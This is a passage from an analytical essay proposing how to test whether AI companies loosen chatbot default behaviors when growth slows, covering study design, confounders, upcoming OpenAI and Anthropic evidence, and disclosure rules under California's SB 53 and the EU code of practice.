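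Even these percentages are too generous, because Fisher's test treats every revision as independent. One company's revisions share staff, lawyers and often a plan. OpenAI's rules on delusions and its rules for teenagers both followed the public alarm over vulnerable users in the summer of 2025, so treating them as independent decisions counts that alarm twice. Periods of slow growth also tend to follow one another. If a company has one fast stretch and then one slow stretch, the slow one has an even chance of being more permissive by luck, no matter how many revisions it contains.

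Counting companies is safer. If one of seven companies slows and its defaults loosen the most, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/7, or 14%. If two slow and they show the two largest shifts, it is 1/21, just under 5%. So a study of seven companies could meet the usual 5% threshold with two slowing companies, but only if those two shifted the most. The companies' decisions would also need to be reasonably independent of each other.

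### Other causes of the same pattern

Comparing companies removes causes that affect them all equally. Others need their own remedy.

| Confounder | How it misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | A better model can safely answer more requests | Score harmful and harmless requests separately |
| Lawsuits | Legal fear hides a commercial wish to loosen | Compare topics in the lawsuits with other topics |
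| Elections | Companies restrict political answers for a few months | Analyze political prompts separately, and compare countries with no election |
| Rivals' launches | A strong rival both slows growth and prompts changes | Check whether fast-growing companies react in the same way |
| Age verification | A company loosens rules once it can identify adults | Test verified adults, unverified users and teenagers separately |
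| Reverse causation | Stricter rules slow growth, and the company then undoes them | Compare the new rules with those from before the tightening |

Researchers can distinguish relaxed rules from better judgment by scoring a model's responses to harmful and harmless requests separately. If the company has only relaxed its rules, the model will answer more of both, whereas a model that has become better at telling them apart will answer more harmless requests but no more harmful ones.

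Rivals' launches are harder to account for, because a launch may cause the slowdown that causes the loosening. Adjusting for launches would then remove part of the effect the hypothesis describes. The clearest evidence would come from slowdowns with some other cause, such as a shortage of computing power that stops a company from serving more customers.

Reverse causation is a real possibility at both companies. OpenAI's finance chief linked lower use of ChatGPT to new content restrictions, and Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. If a company tightens its rules in March, sees growth fall in April and restores the old rules in June, a study that starts in April will show a slowdown followed by a loosening, while one that compares June with February will show no change in the rules.

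The June decision is still informative despite the longer comparison, because the company might have kept its stricter rules if growth had held up. But correcting one change that managers blame for lost users is narrower than loosening rules whenever revenue disappoints, so researchers should report the two separately. If a regulator imposes strict rules in only one country, researchers could also estimate how much those rules slow growth by comparing growth there with growth elsewhere.

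### What each result would mean

Finding the predicted pattern in several separate slowdowns would strongly support the hypothesis. The support would be stronger if larger slowdowns brought larger changes in default behavior, and if the defaults moved back when growth recovered.

Launch decisions could provide the most direct evidence. Suppose a company's records show that before a slowdown it rejected a chatbot version that raised daily use by 1% but failed a sycophancy test, and that after the slowdown it released a version with the same gain and failure. That would show that managers had become willing to accept more harm for the same growth, which the hypothesis claims and comparisons of published rules cannot establish.

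A study that finds no effect counts against the hypothesis only if it was large enough to detect one. Researchers should state beforehand the largest difference they would treat as no effect, such as 3 percentage points, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Evidence that slowing companies consistently tightened their rules more than growing ones would also count against the hypothesis. A single slowing company can't confirm or refute the hypothesis, whether it loosens or tightens its rules, because the claim is about a tendency.

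The rival explanations can be tested with the same data. If advertising matters most, ChatGPT running the same model should be more engaging for users who see ads than for subscribers who don't. If competition matters most, changes should come a few weeks after rivals' launches. If legal exposure matters most, restrictions should tighten mainly on the topics and in the countries that lawsuits and new laws cover. If better models explain the changes, needless refusals should fall without any rise in harmful answers.

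More than one of these could be true. A company might respond to slow growth only if it sells ads, so researchers should also plan to compare slowdowns at companies with and without ads.

### The next two tests

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). He wrote that weekly users and similar measures "require a second step to turn into revenue", and that projects should aim for results within six months instead of two years. Researchers who record ChatGPT's defaults now, before the memo can have had much effect, will have a baseline to compare with later defaults.

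If staff follow the memo, the pressure to raise daily use for its own sake may ease while the pressure to sell subscriptions and ads grows. The Model Spec bans pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". If OpenAI weakened that clause, or if ChatGPT began urging free users to upgrade, the change would fit the hypothesis well. If ChatGPT only became chattier, the link to a revenue target would be less clear.

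But in the memo, Brockman pointed to the planned share offering and the "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" it would bring, not to slow growth. The effects of the offering and of slow growth are hard to separate because the timing of the offering depends on growth. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held. A comparison of the months before and after the listing would therefore use a date that depended partly on growth. The date of the memo, or of OpenAI's confidential filing in June 2026, is a better starting point.

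OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making when it filed confidentially for an IPO (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A public prospectus would replace years of leaked figures with published accounts, which would let researchers date past slowdowns properly. Researchers should publish their definition of a slowdown before the prospectus appears.

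The other test is Anthropic's quarterly results, beginning with those for the last quarter of 2026. Under the rule suggested above, they will determine whether the company has slowed at all. They will take time to appear. Anthropic's first prospectus, filed 26 days after the third quarter ended, left out full results for that quarter. Some people accused the company of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought it hadn't had time to prepare them to the required standard. Monthly tests of Claude can start before the results are published, when graders can't know which months were slow.

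### What companies would have to disclose

Three disclosures would help most. The first is what a company measures when it decides whether to launch a model version, and how much weight it gives each measure. The second is the A/B test results for every version it considered, including those it rejected. The third is the reason for each change to a default behavior, with its date.

OpenAI already gives brief reasons for some changes. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week, explaining that its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. When it shortened a model's thinking time in February 2026, it said only that the change was "based on testing". Readers can't tell whether people got better answers, stayed longer or cost less to serve. Adding one line with the result for each measure would show which of these happened.

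California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires much less than this. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model they release, describing its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also justify any material change to their framework for catastrophic risks within 30 days. The law limits those risks to certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a company could make its chatbot more flattering without having to justify the change under that rule.

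The European Union's code of practice comes closer, because companies that follow it are supposed to report a model's principles, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. However, they report these to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also contrasts the EU's disclosures to regulators with California's public reports.

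The code may also not require companies to describe most of the behavior relevant to this hypothesis. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that companies need to describe only behavior that is significantly relevant to systemic risks, such as loss of control over a model. A slightly warmer tone probably wouldn't qualify, although serious manipulation might. Chan also argues that companies must supply the system prompts for all their own products that use the model. If the AI Office accepts that reading, it could see some changes that the public can't, including a prompt that makes a chatbot more conversational.

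Neither California's reporting rules nor the code's list for specifications includes A/B test results, launch metrics or the reason for an ordinary change of tone. Other laws may lead to the disclosure of some of this information case by case. The state attorneys general have already demanded OpenAI's records on user retention, and Anthropic disclosed the possible cost of its stricter enforcement in a prospectus.

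Companies would object that rivals could learn from their test results. California's law already lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents it requires, as long as they describe what they removed and why. A similar rule could let a company publish the direction of each result and give the exact figures to an independent auditor. The direction would often be enough to answer this question, provided the company also had to list the versions it rejected.
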